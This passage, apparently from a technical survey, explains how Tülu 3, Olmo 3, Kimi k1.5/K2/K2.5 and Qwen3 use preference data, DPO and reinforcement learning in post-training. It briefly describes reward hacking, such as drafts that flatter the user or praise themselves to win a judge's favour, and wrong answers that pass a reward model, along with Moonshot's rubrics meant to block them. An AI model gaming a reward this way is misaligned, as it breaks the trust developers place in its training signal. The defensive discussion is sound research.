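For the 8B Tülu 3 model, DPO accounted for 4.1 of the 4.5 points gained after SFT. On MATH, DPO added about six times as much as RLVR did, although RLVR trained on MATH's own training problems. Preference tuning therefore improved much more than tone. The exception was safety, which fell after both DPO and RLVR.

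Ai2 also used preference data indirectly in the RLVR stage. PPO needs a second network, the value model, which GRPO doesn't use. Ai2 trained a reward model on the 8B preference mix and initialized the value model from it, because this gave better results than starting from the DPO model. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave worse results on GSM8K and made the average scores noisier, so Ai2 rewarded only correct answers.

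Ai2's first update after R1 was Tülu 3.1, an 8B model from February 2025. It kept the SFT and DPO stages and changed only the reinforcement learning. Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO, so the recipe no longer needed the reward model, which was trained on the preference pairs. It still used the pairs for DPO, their main purpose.

OLMo 2, the model family before Olmo 3, also used GPT-4o as a judge. Geng and colleagues say its preference data was built in nearly the same way as Tülu 3's.

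### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues asked whether the judge and the strong responses were necessary. Their method labels one model's response as chosen and the response of a smaller model in the same family as rejected, and nobody checks which is better. The smaller model's response is sometimes better, so that pair is mislabeled, but the larger model's responses are better on average. "Delta" refers to this difference in quality.

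The main experiment kept Tülu 3's prompts and 8B SFT model and replaced only the preference pairs. Qwen2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. Generating this data took about 6% of the computation used to generate Tülu 3's responses, and there were no GPT-4o ratings to pay for.

| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B SFT | Score of the model behind the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
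|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many models | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |

These averages cover 11 benchmarks and exclude safety, so they differ from those in the previous table. A lead of 0.4 points over the original data is too small to call an improvement, but matching that data is notable because Qwen2.5 3B was about as good as the model it helped to train. Even pairs from two clearly worse models gave a gain of 2.1 points.

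Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the best of these datasets, and its labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from training on the rule's labels. The result also held for the 7B OLMo 2 model, which scored 55.0 with the weak pairs and 54.8 with its original preference data.

The chosen responses have to be sufficiently better than the rejected ones. Across 21 pairings of Qwen2.5 models, the benefit grew until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that in these cases DPO was lowering the probability of rejected responses that were better than Tülu's own.

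### Why imitating the chosen responses doesn't work

SFT on the chosen responses alone doesn't produce a similar gain, so they don't contain all the useful information. In a pilot experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Geng and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback restricted to responses from weaker models. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

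A toy experiment illustrates the reason. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the number to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged. SFT had moved the model toward three headings, while DPO had trained it to write more of them. DPO can overshoot this far when the data doesn't indicate a sensible limit.

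Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the effect for a simple classifier. The student labels each data point $x$ as 0 or 1, and two teachers do the same. Training the student to imitate a label $y$ moves its parameters by $(y-p)\,x$, where $p$ is the student's own predicted probability of a 1. Preferring the better teacher's label $y_c$ to the worse teacher's label $y_r$ means subtracting one update from the other:

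$$(y_c - p)\,x - (y_r - p)\,x = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

The student's prediction cancels. Points on which the teachers agree, including those they both get wrong, contribute nothing.

Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of its angle to the correct direction. Averaged over many points, the update follows the difference between the two teachers' directions. The component of that difference along the correct direction is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, the better teacher's cosine minus the worse teacher's. For example, teachers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 are 60% and 53% accurate, and a student with a cosine of 0.6 is 70% accurate. Imitating the better teacher would pull the student toward 60%, but training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's moves it 0.2 units in the correct direction.

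The rest of the update comes from the teachers' mistakes. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine and $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In the example the first term is 0.128, so $s$ must stay below 0.21. It usually will, because randomly chosen directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Training also has to stop in time, before the student picks up the teachers' mistakes. A language model is not a linear classifier, so the proof shows how weak pairs can help a stronger model without guaranteeing that they will.

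Later evidence suggests that the large gains at 7B and 8B may not carry over to every model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested several pairs of Qwen3 models, including 32B over 0.6B, the pair Ai2 had used for Olmo 3. In several comparisons, that pair changed the average score by between −0.14% and +0.67%. A mismatch between model and prompts is unlikely to explain this, because some of these tests used the 1B OLMo 2 model with the prompts Ai2 had assembled for it.

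### Olmo 3 Think

Ai2 adopted the size rule for all 200,000 Think pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote each chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote each rejected one, both with reasoning included. Ettinger and colleagues say Ai2 dropped the judge because Tülu 3's method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models at the time exposed their reasoning.

Ettinger and colleagues also gave preference tuning a different purpose, using it to improve reasoning after imitation had stopped working. Most earlier open reasoning models had skipped it because developers thought of it mainly as a way to match human tastes. About 21% of the Think pairs have maths or coding prompts, for which a program could have checked the answers. Under the size rule, the 32B model's solution is chosen over the 0.6B model's even when the 32B model is wrong and the 0.6B model is right.

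On a development version of the 7B model, Ai2 repeated the comparison between imitation and preference tuning:

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores. This is harder to explain than Geng and colleagues' results, because Qwen3 32B was far better than the model being trained. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that its responses were still weaker than the reasoning traces Olmo had already seen in SFT, but they don't test this directly.

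Ai2 also published the experiment that most developers leave out, in which it removed the preference stage and ran RLVR directly after SFT:

| Stages for the 7B Think model | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 |

Leaving out DPO lowered the average by 2.2 points, and leaving out RLVR lowered it by 1.4. So even in a reasoning model trained after R1, the preference stage contributed at least as much to this average as 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. But these numbers come from single runs, and about a third of the 2.2 points comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark in Ai2's suite. Without GPQA, the drop from leaving out DPO is about 1.6 points.

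The benefit varied by task. On OMEGA, a maths benchmark that the reinforcement learning data targets directly, models trained from both starting points reached a similar level. Reinforcement learning barely improved AlpacaEval scores, and the DPO model kept its lead there. DPO also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem was correct. This matters for reinforcement learning with GRPO because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails.

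Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think 32B with reinforcement learning for 750 steps and later continued to 2,300 steps to make Olmo 3.1, which showed how longer training changes the effects of DPO. IFBench tests how precisely a model follows unfamiliar constraints.

| 32B Think | SFT | DPO | Olmo 3 (750 steps) | Olmo 3.1 (2,300 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
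| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but reinforcement learning then reversed the entire gain. Maths and especially instruction-following improved a great deal over the same steps. The coding improvement from DPO survived, so extended reinforcement learning didn't erase everything the model gained from the preference stage.

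### Olmo 3 Instruct

Ai2 still used a language model to judge responses for the Instruct model's preference data. It first tried to update the older pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using better models to write the responses. The new data was no better than the OLMo 2 preference data. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the responses were now good, which left too little difference within each pair.

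Ai2 fixed this in Olmo 3 by making the rejected responses worse. It generated some of the responses to every prompt with weak models and used the lowest-rated response as the rejected one, whereas Tülu 3 had picked the rejected response at random.

| Preference data for a 7B Instruct model | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1 judge with stronger response models | 55.4 |
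| The same, with weak models included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 |
| Size rule and GPT-4.1 judge | 60.4 |

Ai2 bases its claim that the two kinds of pairs complement each other on the last row. Most of the advantage over the size rule alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The judge's pairs added about one point on average across the other eight benchmarks. IF-Eval and AlpacaEval improved by around four points each, so the judge may still be worth using for a chat model.

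Ai2 added 10,000 pairs in which the two conversations differ only in the last turn. It also corrected for length, as DeepSeek had. Large models write longer responses than small ones, so the size rule trains a model to be wordy, just as a judge's bias toward long responses does. For chat and multi-turn prompts, Ai2 kept only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some maths scores after DPO, but the staff who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise version. The 7B model also performed better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because shorter answers made better use of its 8,000-token limit.

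People still expressed preferences in these trials, which Ai2 calls "vibe tests", but they were judging whole models. Ai2 started reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. It then used another vibe test to help choose the final model. The count of pairs doesn't include any of these judgements.

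Reinforcement learning after DPO had more effect on Instruct than on Tülu 3. The 32B model's AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 to 23.3 with DPO and then to 57.9 with reinforcement learning. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO but fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning.

### The AI judge inside the reward

In reinforcement learning, Tülu 3 rewarded only answers that a program could verify. Olmo 3 also includes general chat prompts, for which an AI judge, Qwen3 32B, scores each response between 0 and 1. The judge receives a reference answer for some prompts, and for open-ended ones it assesses quality alone. Chat prompts make up 20% of the reinforcement learning prompts for Think and 29% for Instruct.

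Scores for open-ended responses serve as preference data even though the responses aren't paired. For Olmo 3 Think, the Qwen3 model that wrote every chosen response in the DPO data also scores chat responses during reinforcement learning, with its reasoning mode turned off for scoring. Its strengths and habits therefore influence Olmo at both stages.

Ai2 included chat prompts partly to keep training on other tasks from hurting chat performance. When it trained a 7B model only on instruction-following constraints, IF-Eval scores rose but AlpacaEval scores fell. With the full mixture, IF-Eval improved about as much and AlpacaEval stayed high. In the longer 32B run, however, AlpacaEval fell back to its SFT level despite the judge.

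### How many pairs per reinforcement learning prompt?

The ratio of preference pairs to reinforcement learning prompts roughly measures how the balance shifted. The last column excludes the chat prompts scored by the AI judge.

| Model | Pairs per prompt | Pairs per prompt without chat |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B and Tülu 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 1.9 | 2.4 |
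| Olmo 3 Instruct | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Ai2 kept using preference data in Olmo 3. The ratio of preference pairs to reinforcement learning prompts fell by a factor of about five to six from the Tülu 3 8B model, mainly because Ai2 added prompts. Compared with Tülu 3 8B, Olmo 3 Think has 26% fewer pairs and 3.5 times as many prompts, and Olmo 3 Instruct has 4% fewer pairs and 5.7 times as many prompts.

The ratio also reflects dataset size, not how much a model learned from each dataset. Ai2 tuned the number of DPO pairs because scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the final models may have trained on fewer pairs than the datasets contain. In reinforcement learning, a model can train on the same prompt many times, producing new responses each time. Olmo 3.1 Think trained on the same prompts as Olmo 3 Think for three times as many steps,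 but the ratio is the same for both.

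## Does the preference data in Kimi k1.5 and its successors record anyone's preferences?

Some of it does, but not in the form of preference pairs. While building the training data for Kimi k1.5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had people rank responses, then turned the results into SFT examples. It built its preference pairs using a rule about length. Its two reward-model datasets record whether answers are correct, although they resemble preference data. From Kimi K2 onward, the model compares its own responses under Moonshot's rubrics.

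K1.5 appeared in January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek-R1. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describes three kinds of data that someone counting preferences might include. (Moonshot's researchers publish under the name Kimi Team.)

| K1.5 data | Size | What each record contains | Preference data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' rankings | Not disclosed | An order of several responses | Yes, human |
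| Reward-model training data | About 800,000 examples for each of two models | Whether a response matches a reference answer | No |
| DPO pairs | Not disclosed | A short correct response over a longer one | Yes, rule-built |

### Rankings that became SFT examples

For writing, question answering and other non-reasoning tasks, Moonshot trained a seed model on a seed dataset from human annotators, then used the model to generate several responses to each of a wide range of prompts. Annotators ranked the responses and refined the best one, which became the SFT example.

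Suppose the seed model writes four versions of the tactful email, and an annotator ranks them and softens a sentence in the best one. The ranking contains six preference pairs, but Moonshot reports using only the edited email. Meta's annotators did similar work for Llama 3, and Meta kept the rankings as preference data. The same annotation work can therefore add to one developer's count of preference pairs and leave another's at zero.

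K1.5's SFT data contains about one million text examples. Moonshot lists 500,000 for general question answering, 200,000 for coding, 200,000 for maths and science, 20,000 for long documents and 5,000 for creative writing, which add up to only 925,000. The company doesn't disclose how many examples came from ranked responses, or how many responses annotators ranked per prompt.

For maths and coding, Moonshot sampled solutions and kept the ones that passed verification. It considered rules and reward models "more accurate and efficient than human judgment" for these tasks. So it had already limited human ranking to tasks that were hard to check.

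### Two reward models that check answers

Moonshot trained two correctness reward models, each on about 800,000 examples, to recognise equivalent maths answers such as $a^2-4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$. Both models receive the question, the reference answer and the response.

The first reward model, which Moonshot calls the Classic RM, outputs a single number indicating whether the response is correct. Moonshot modelled it on InstructGPT's reward model, so a reader could easily assume that it also learned from human rankings. The second, the Chain-of-Thought RM, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it is a generative reward model too.

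If the two datasets don't overlap, they contain about 1.6 million examples, more than the 1.4 million human comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. Counting these examples as preference data would suggest that k1.5 used more of it than Llama 2, although their labels concern only correctness. Moonshot doesn't disclose who or what labelled the examples.

In manual spot checks, the Classic RM was correct about 84.4% of the time and the Chain-of-Thought RM 98.5%. Moonshot used the Chain-of-Thought RM for reinforcement learning, where errors matter a lot because training compares several responses to the same problem. If errors were independent, the chance of misjudging at least one response in a group of eight would be 74% for the Classic RM and 11% for the Chain-of-Thought RM.

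Moonshot doesn't disclose how many verdicts its staff checked or how it selected them. The second model is probably more accurate, since a gap of 14 points would be unlikely to arise by chance even with only 100 checks per model. But with a sample that small, the 98.5% figure could be off by a few points. The figures also don't separate wrong answers that passed from right answers that failed, and a model can learn to exploit only the first kind of error.

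The spot checks also don't measure whether the reasoning was sound, and a response can reach the right answer through faulty steps. To reduce this problem, Moonshot removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from the reinforcement learning data. It also removed general questions whose answers a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning.

Moonshot describes no preference reward model in k1.5's reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek used one in the last 400 steps of R1.

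### Pairs built from length

K1.5's long reasoning improved its accuracy but made it expensive to use. Moonshot also says that people often dislike overthinking, though it gives no measurements. It therefore tried several "long2short" methods, including DPO, to produce a model that reasons more briefly.

To build the pairs, Moonshot sampled several responses to each problem from the long-reasoning model. It used the shortest correct response as the chosen one. It rejected wrong responses that were longer than the chosen one and correct responses that were at least 1.5 times as long.

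Suppose the model answers the pens question eight times. The lengths here are invented.

| Response | Length in tokens | Role in the DPO data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | Chosen |
| Correct | 550 | Unused, because it is under 600 tokens |
| Correct | 640 | Rejected |
| Correct | 900 | Rejected |
| Wrong | 300 | Unused, because it is shorter than the chosen response |
| Wrong | 450 | Rejected |
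| Wrong | 700 | Rejected |
| Wrong | 1,200 | Rejected |

If Moonshot used every eligible response, this problem would produce five preference pairs: three that rank a correct response above a wrong one, and two that rank one correct response above another only because it is shorter. The 640-token response might explain the calculation more clearly, but the rule would still reject it. Nobody reads either response, so the pairs record a general assumption about what people like, not any individual's judgement.

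The rejected response is longer in every pair, so no pair penalizes a response for being too short. DPO can overshoot on such data, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings. Moonshot's rule is safer in one respect, because the chosen response is always correct, but it sets no length at which an answer is short enough.

### How DPO compared with other ways of shortening answers

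Moonshot tested three alternatives. The simplest was model merging, which averages the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model without further training. In shortest rejection sampling, Moonshot sampled eight responses to each question and used the shortest correct one for SFT. In the example, the model would be trained on the 400-token response.

The third alternative was a second phase of reinforcement learning with a length penalty and a much lower limit on response length. For a response of length $\ell_i$, Moonshot calculates

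$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct response receives $\lambda_i$ as its length reward. A wrong response receives $\lambda_i$ only if it is negative, and otherwise zero, so a wrong answer never earns anything for being short. In the example, the four correct responses get 0.39, 0.22, 0.12 and −0.17, from shortest to longest. The 1,200-token wrong response gets −0.5 and the other wrong ones get zero. Moonshot multiplies these values by a weight, which it doesn't disclose, and adds them to the reward for correctness.

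This method has more in common with DPO than it may seem. Both start from the same equation for a response's reward. DPO cancels its normalising term, while Moonshot's algorithm approximates the term with the group's average reward $\bar r$ and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y)-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that generated the responses, and $\tau$ controls how far training moves the model away from it. The loss is lowest when a response's log-probability has changed by $(r-\bar r)/\tau$, so, as with GRPO, responses with above-average rewards become more likely. The reward also measures how much better one response is than another, which a DPO pair does not.

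Reinforcement learning gave the best token efficiency, meaning accuracy relative to the number of tokens used. The resulting model scored 60.8 on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs, and used an average of 3,272 tokens per response. The full long-reasoning k1.5 scored 77.5, so shortening the responses still reduced accuracy. Moonshot published the AIME results of DPO, merging and shortest rejection sampling only as points on a graph and doesn't rank the three in the text.

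The comparison doesn't show that DPO is inherently worse at shortening answers. Moonshot doesn't disclose how many pairs it used or how much compute each method received, and the reinforcement learning run had both a tighter length limit and a different training signal. In Moonshot's main results, the short-answer version of k1.5 has the same AIME score as that run, 60.8, so the DPO pairs may have had no part in that model.

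In a separate experiment on maths problems, Moonshot compared its algorithm with ReST, a method that repeatedly trains the model on its own best responses without penalising wrong ones. Moonshot's algorithm needed fewer training samples to reach similar accuracy. As with delta learning, the worse responses were useful for training.

### K2 compares its own responses

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2, a model with about one trillion parameters, in July 2025. Its training extended reinforcement learning to creative writing and open-ended questions, for which k1.5's correctness rewards were of no use. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) calls the new reward a "self-critique rubric reward". As the actor, K2 generates several responses to a prompt, and as the critic, it compares them in pairs and ranks them.

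The critic uses three kinds of rubric:

- Core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
- Prescriptive rubrics ban compliments at the start of a response and sentences that explain why the response is good.
- Further rubrics from Moonshot's data team apply to particular kinds of instruction.

Suppose one of K2's drafts of the tactful email begins by praising the user's thoughtful request, and another ends by pointing out how considerate its own wording is. The prescriptive rubrics ban both. Moonshot added these bans to prevent reward hacking, because such tricks could lead a judge to favor a draft without making the email better. Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against what it has already learned in training about good responses.

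If the critic compared every pair in a group of eight responses, one prompt would produce 28 AI-labelled preferences. Moonshot doesn't disclose how many comparisons the critic makes or how a ranking becomes a numerical reward.

To prepare K2 to act as a critic, Moonshot trained it during SFT on a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets. Moonshot doesn't name the datasets, give their sizes or disclose who labelled them. The in-house data could include rankings like those k1.5's annotators made, but Moonshot doesn't say so.

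Moonshot kept updating the critic during reinforcement learning, using K2's responses to problems with verifiable rewards. If the critic chose an answer of €9 to the pens question, for instance, checking the answer would expose the mistake and training could correct it. Moonshot wanted the critic's judgement to improve along with the model, including on tasks that have no correct answer.

The critic's improvement on verifiable problems may not carry over to subjective judgments. Learning to spot a wrong price may help it notice a factual error in an email, but gives it no evidence about tact. If the critic favors the same kinds of responses as the actor, it might also overlook recurring faults in the actor's responses, and verifiable problems would correct this only where those faults lead to wrong answers. Moonshot claims that the method improved K2's creative writing and its understanding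 of what users want, but reports no comparison with a version of K2 trained without the critic or with a fixed one.

On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 human votes. As with R1, the votes can't isolate the effect of one part of the training.

### What people contributed to K2

Moonshot used human work in many parts of K2's post-training, but only some of it expresses a preference.

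| Material | Use | Does it express a preference? |
|---|---|---|
| The data team's rubrics | Guide the critic's comparisons | Yes |
| Preference datasets | Prepare K2 to act as critic | Yes, but the labellers are not disclosed |
| Human judgements of response quality | Help select SFT examples, alongside language models | Yes |
| Hand-selected examples | Give K2 good responses to imitate during reinforcement learning | Yes, through the selection |
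| Expert-annotated questions and human-written unit tests | Supply verifiable rewards | No |

The preferences of k1.5's annotators may also have reached K2 through distillation, because Moonshot used k1.5 to generate candidate responses for K2's SFT data.

Thousands of human comparisons record how various people reacted to particular responses, including their disagreements, while a rubric lets a small group state a general standard that the critic applies to every response. Moonshot describes the core rubrics as the values it wants its assistant to have, so they are best understood as the company's preferences. It doesn't report testing whether users share them.

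Moonshot acknowledges that its rules may make K2 sound more certain than it should when a question is ambiguous, because they discourage disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear recommendation. More pairs wouldn't fix this if the critic labelled them all under the same rules.

Several other judges in K2's pipeline don't record preferences in this sense. For example, one model checks whether the source material supports each factual claim in a response, and another checks whether an attempt to get around the safety training succeeded. Counting every language-model judge would therefore overstate K2's reliance on preferences, just as counting every reward-model example would overstate k1.5's.

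### Preferences on top of verification in K2.5

Moonshot expanded the role of preferences in K2.5, released in early 2026. K2's self-critique reward covered tasks without a verifiable answer. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes generative reward models that also score the work of coding and search agents, alongside the verified rewards for those tasks.

For a website, a program might check that every button works while the generative reward model assesses whether the page looks good. Moonshot lists the visual quality of finished work among its criteria, along with helpfulness, relevance and an appropriate level of detail. These tasks still use preferences alongside verifiable rewards, because two programs can pass the same tests and differ in ways users care about.

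The standards still come from Moonshot, which says the reward models follow its "internal value criteria". To make reward hacking harder, it uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so a model can't succeed by satisfying just one. Moonshot doesn't disclose how much preference data went into these reward models, who labelled it, or how it weights the models' scores against the verified rewards. K2.5's SFT examples include responses from K2 and K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, so the older critic's preferences could have influenced K2.5 too.

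Moonshot followed K2.5 with K2.6 in April 2026, according to the references in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). It then released K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) left the details of K3's training to a separate technical report. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the report argues in its introduction that open developers have advanced quickly in reinforcement learning and other later-stage computation but have barely increased the size of their models.

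### From length pairs to length rewards

Moonshot continued to favour shorter answers after k1.5, but its later reports describe doing so through the reward. For K2, it set a token limit for each type of task, then cut off and penalised responses that exceeded it. This worked, but Moonshot later found that models trained under strict limits made poor use of extra tokens. They had learned to stop early even on problems that needed more reasoning.

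K2.5 addresses this with Toggle, which alternates between two phases. In one phase, the model may reason up to the maximum length. In the other, a response gets no reward if it exceeds the length budget for its problem, but this limit applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. Moonshot bases the budget on the lengths of correct responses at the start of training.

With the eight invented responses to the pens question, a budget set at the median correct length would be 595 tokens. Half of the responses are correct. If the required success rate were 40%, the limit would apply, and the correct responses of 640 and 900 tokens would receive no reward in that phase but full rewards in the other. If the required rate were 60%, the limit wouldn't apply, and the model could keep using long responses until it became more reliable.

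When Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, responses became 25–30% shorter on average with almost no loss in performance. Training only on maths and programming also shortened responses on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks that cover other subjects, but slightly reduced accuracy. Toggle has the same goal as k1.5's DPO pairs, which is to shorten answers, but it needs no preference pairs. A count of preference data would therefore show a decline even though Moonshot still wanted shorter answers.

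## Which recipes moved preferences into a final general reinforcement learning stage?

Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 are the clearest examples. Alibaba and Z.ai, the Chinese companies that developed them, each ended a 2025 recipe with reinforcement learning on a broad mix of tasks, and each scored some of the responses with a reward model trained on human preferences. Z.ai kept this general stage for GLM-5 in 2026 but added distillation after it. DeepSeek dropped its final general stage with V4 and now scores open-ended responses earlier, while it trains specialist models. All three companies explain how they score such responses, but none says how many human judgements the scores are based on.

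### Qwen3's four stages

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025, about three months after R1. The models can write out their reasoning before they answer (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), published in May, describes four stages of post-training for the two largest of the eight models. The team distilled the other six from those two.

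The first stage is SFT on long reasoning traces. To choose the problems, the team used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove prompts whose answers are hard to verify, including requests for general writing such as a tactful email. The same model removed problems it could solve without reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. When QwQ-32B kept failing on a problem, human annotators checked the accuracy of its solutions. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers, obvious guesswork, heavy repetition or abrupt changes of language or style. A few of these filters reflect taste, but the team reports no ranking of one solution over another.

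The second stage is reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems, each with a way to verify the answer. The Qwen team calls these "query-verifier pairs", which are unrelated to preference pairs. DeepSeek's table for R1 lists about 20 times as many reasoning prompts. The Qwen team picked problems that were new to the model, hard but learnable, and spread across many subjects, and sampled many responses to each. In 170 training steps, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

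Even 10,000 human comparisons, a tiny set next to Llama 2's 1.4 million, would outnumber these problems by more than two to one.

In the third stage, the team used SFT to add the non-thinking mode. The second-stage model wrote the thinking examples, and the team used rejection sampling to keep the good ones. The non-thinking examples cover writing, role-play, translation and other everyday tasks, and the team assessed their quality with automatically generated checklists. A checklist for the email might include stating the decision and giving a reason. Qwen3's SFT data therefore reflected judgements of quality before the general RL stage began.

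General reinforcement learning is the fourth stage. It covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, and uses three kinds of reward:

| Reward | What it could score | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Whether the email is under 150 words | A program |
| AI judge with a reference answer | Whether a loosely worded answer to the pens question is right | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the reference |
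| Preference reward model | Whether the email is tactful | Human preference data |

The preference reward model doesn't need a reference answer, so it can score responses to a much wider range of prompts. The team used it to make responses more helpful and engaging.

The Qwen team doesn't disclose how many human comparisons it used. It also doesn't say how many prompts in this stage relied on the preference reward model, so the share of reinforcement learning driven by preferences is unknown. The only evidence that the data is human is the phrase "human preference data", since the team describes no annotators or guidelines.

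### What the general stage improved and what it cost

The team tested Qwen3-32B after each stage from the second onward. In the table, CounterFactQA contains questions built on false premises, Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns, and LengthCtrl tests creative writing to a set length. BFCL and ToolUse test whether the model calls software tools correctly. CounterFactQA, LengthCtrl and ToolUse are the team's own benchmarks.

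| Benchmark | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Thinking, after mode fusion | Thinking, after general RL | Non-thinking, after mode fusion | Non-thinking, after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| IF-Eval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 70.7 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
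| BFCL v3 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

General reinforcement learning raised every chat, instruction-following and tool score in both modes. It also raised the model's score on the team's test of switching modes on request from 88.7 to 98.9.

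The preference reward model probably explains only part of the gains. The biggest gains were in tool use and mode switching, where a rule can check whether the model did the right thing. Arena-Hard, whose judge compares whole responses, is the closest match to what a preference reward model measures, and Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points on it in thinking mode. The model had already scored 86.8 before any general training, so it had little room to improve. A run with only the other two rewards would show how much the preference reward model contributed, but the stage-by-stage results don't include one.

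In thinking mode, AIME and LiveCodeBench scores fell. The Qwen team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to handle hard problems, and chose to accept the loss to make the model more versatile.

The table supports a narrower version of that explanation. The AIME score fell 2.4 points, 1.9 of them during mode fusion, before the preference reward model was used. The remaining half-point loss is tiny on a test with 30 problems. LiveCodeBench is better evidence that the general stage hurt performance, since the score fell 2.7 points, 1.5 of them during that stage. In non-thinking mode, however, both scores rose during general reinforcement learning, so any damage was specific to long reasoning.

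R1's scores on AIME and Codeforces rose during its last stage, so a general stage doesn't necessarily reduce a model's maths or coding ability. The choice of prompts may be one difference between R1 and Qwen3. DeepSeek kept training R1 on reasoning problems throughout that stage, while the Qwen team lists instruction-following, formatting, preference alignment, tool use and specialised scenarios as its targets, with no mention of maths or competitive programming. If Qwen3 was no longer trained on these, some forgetting would be unsurprising even with perfect reward models.

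### An AI judge in place of the reward model

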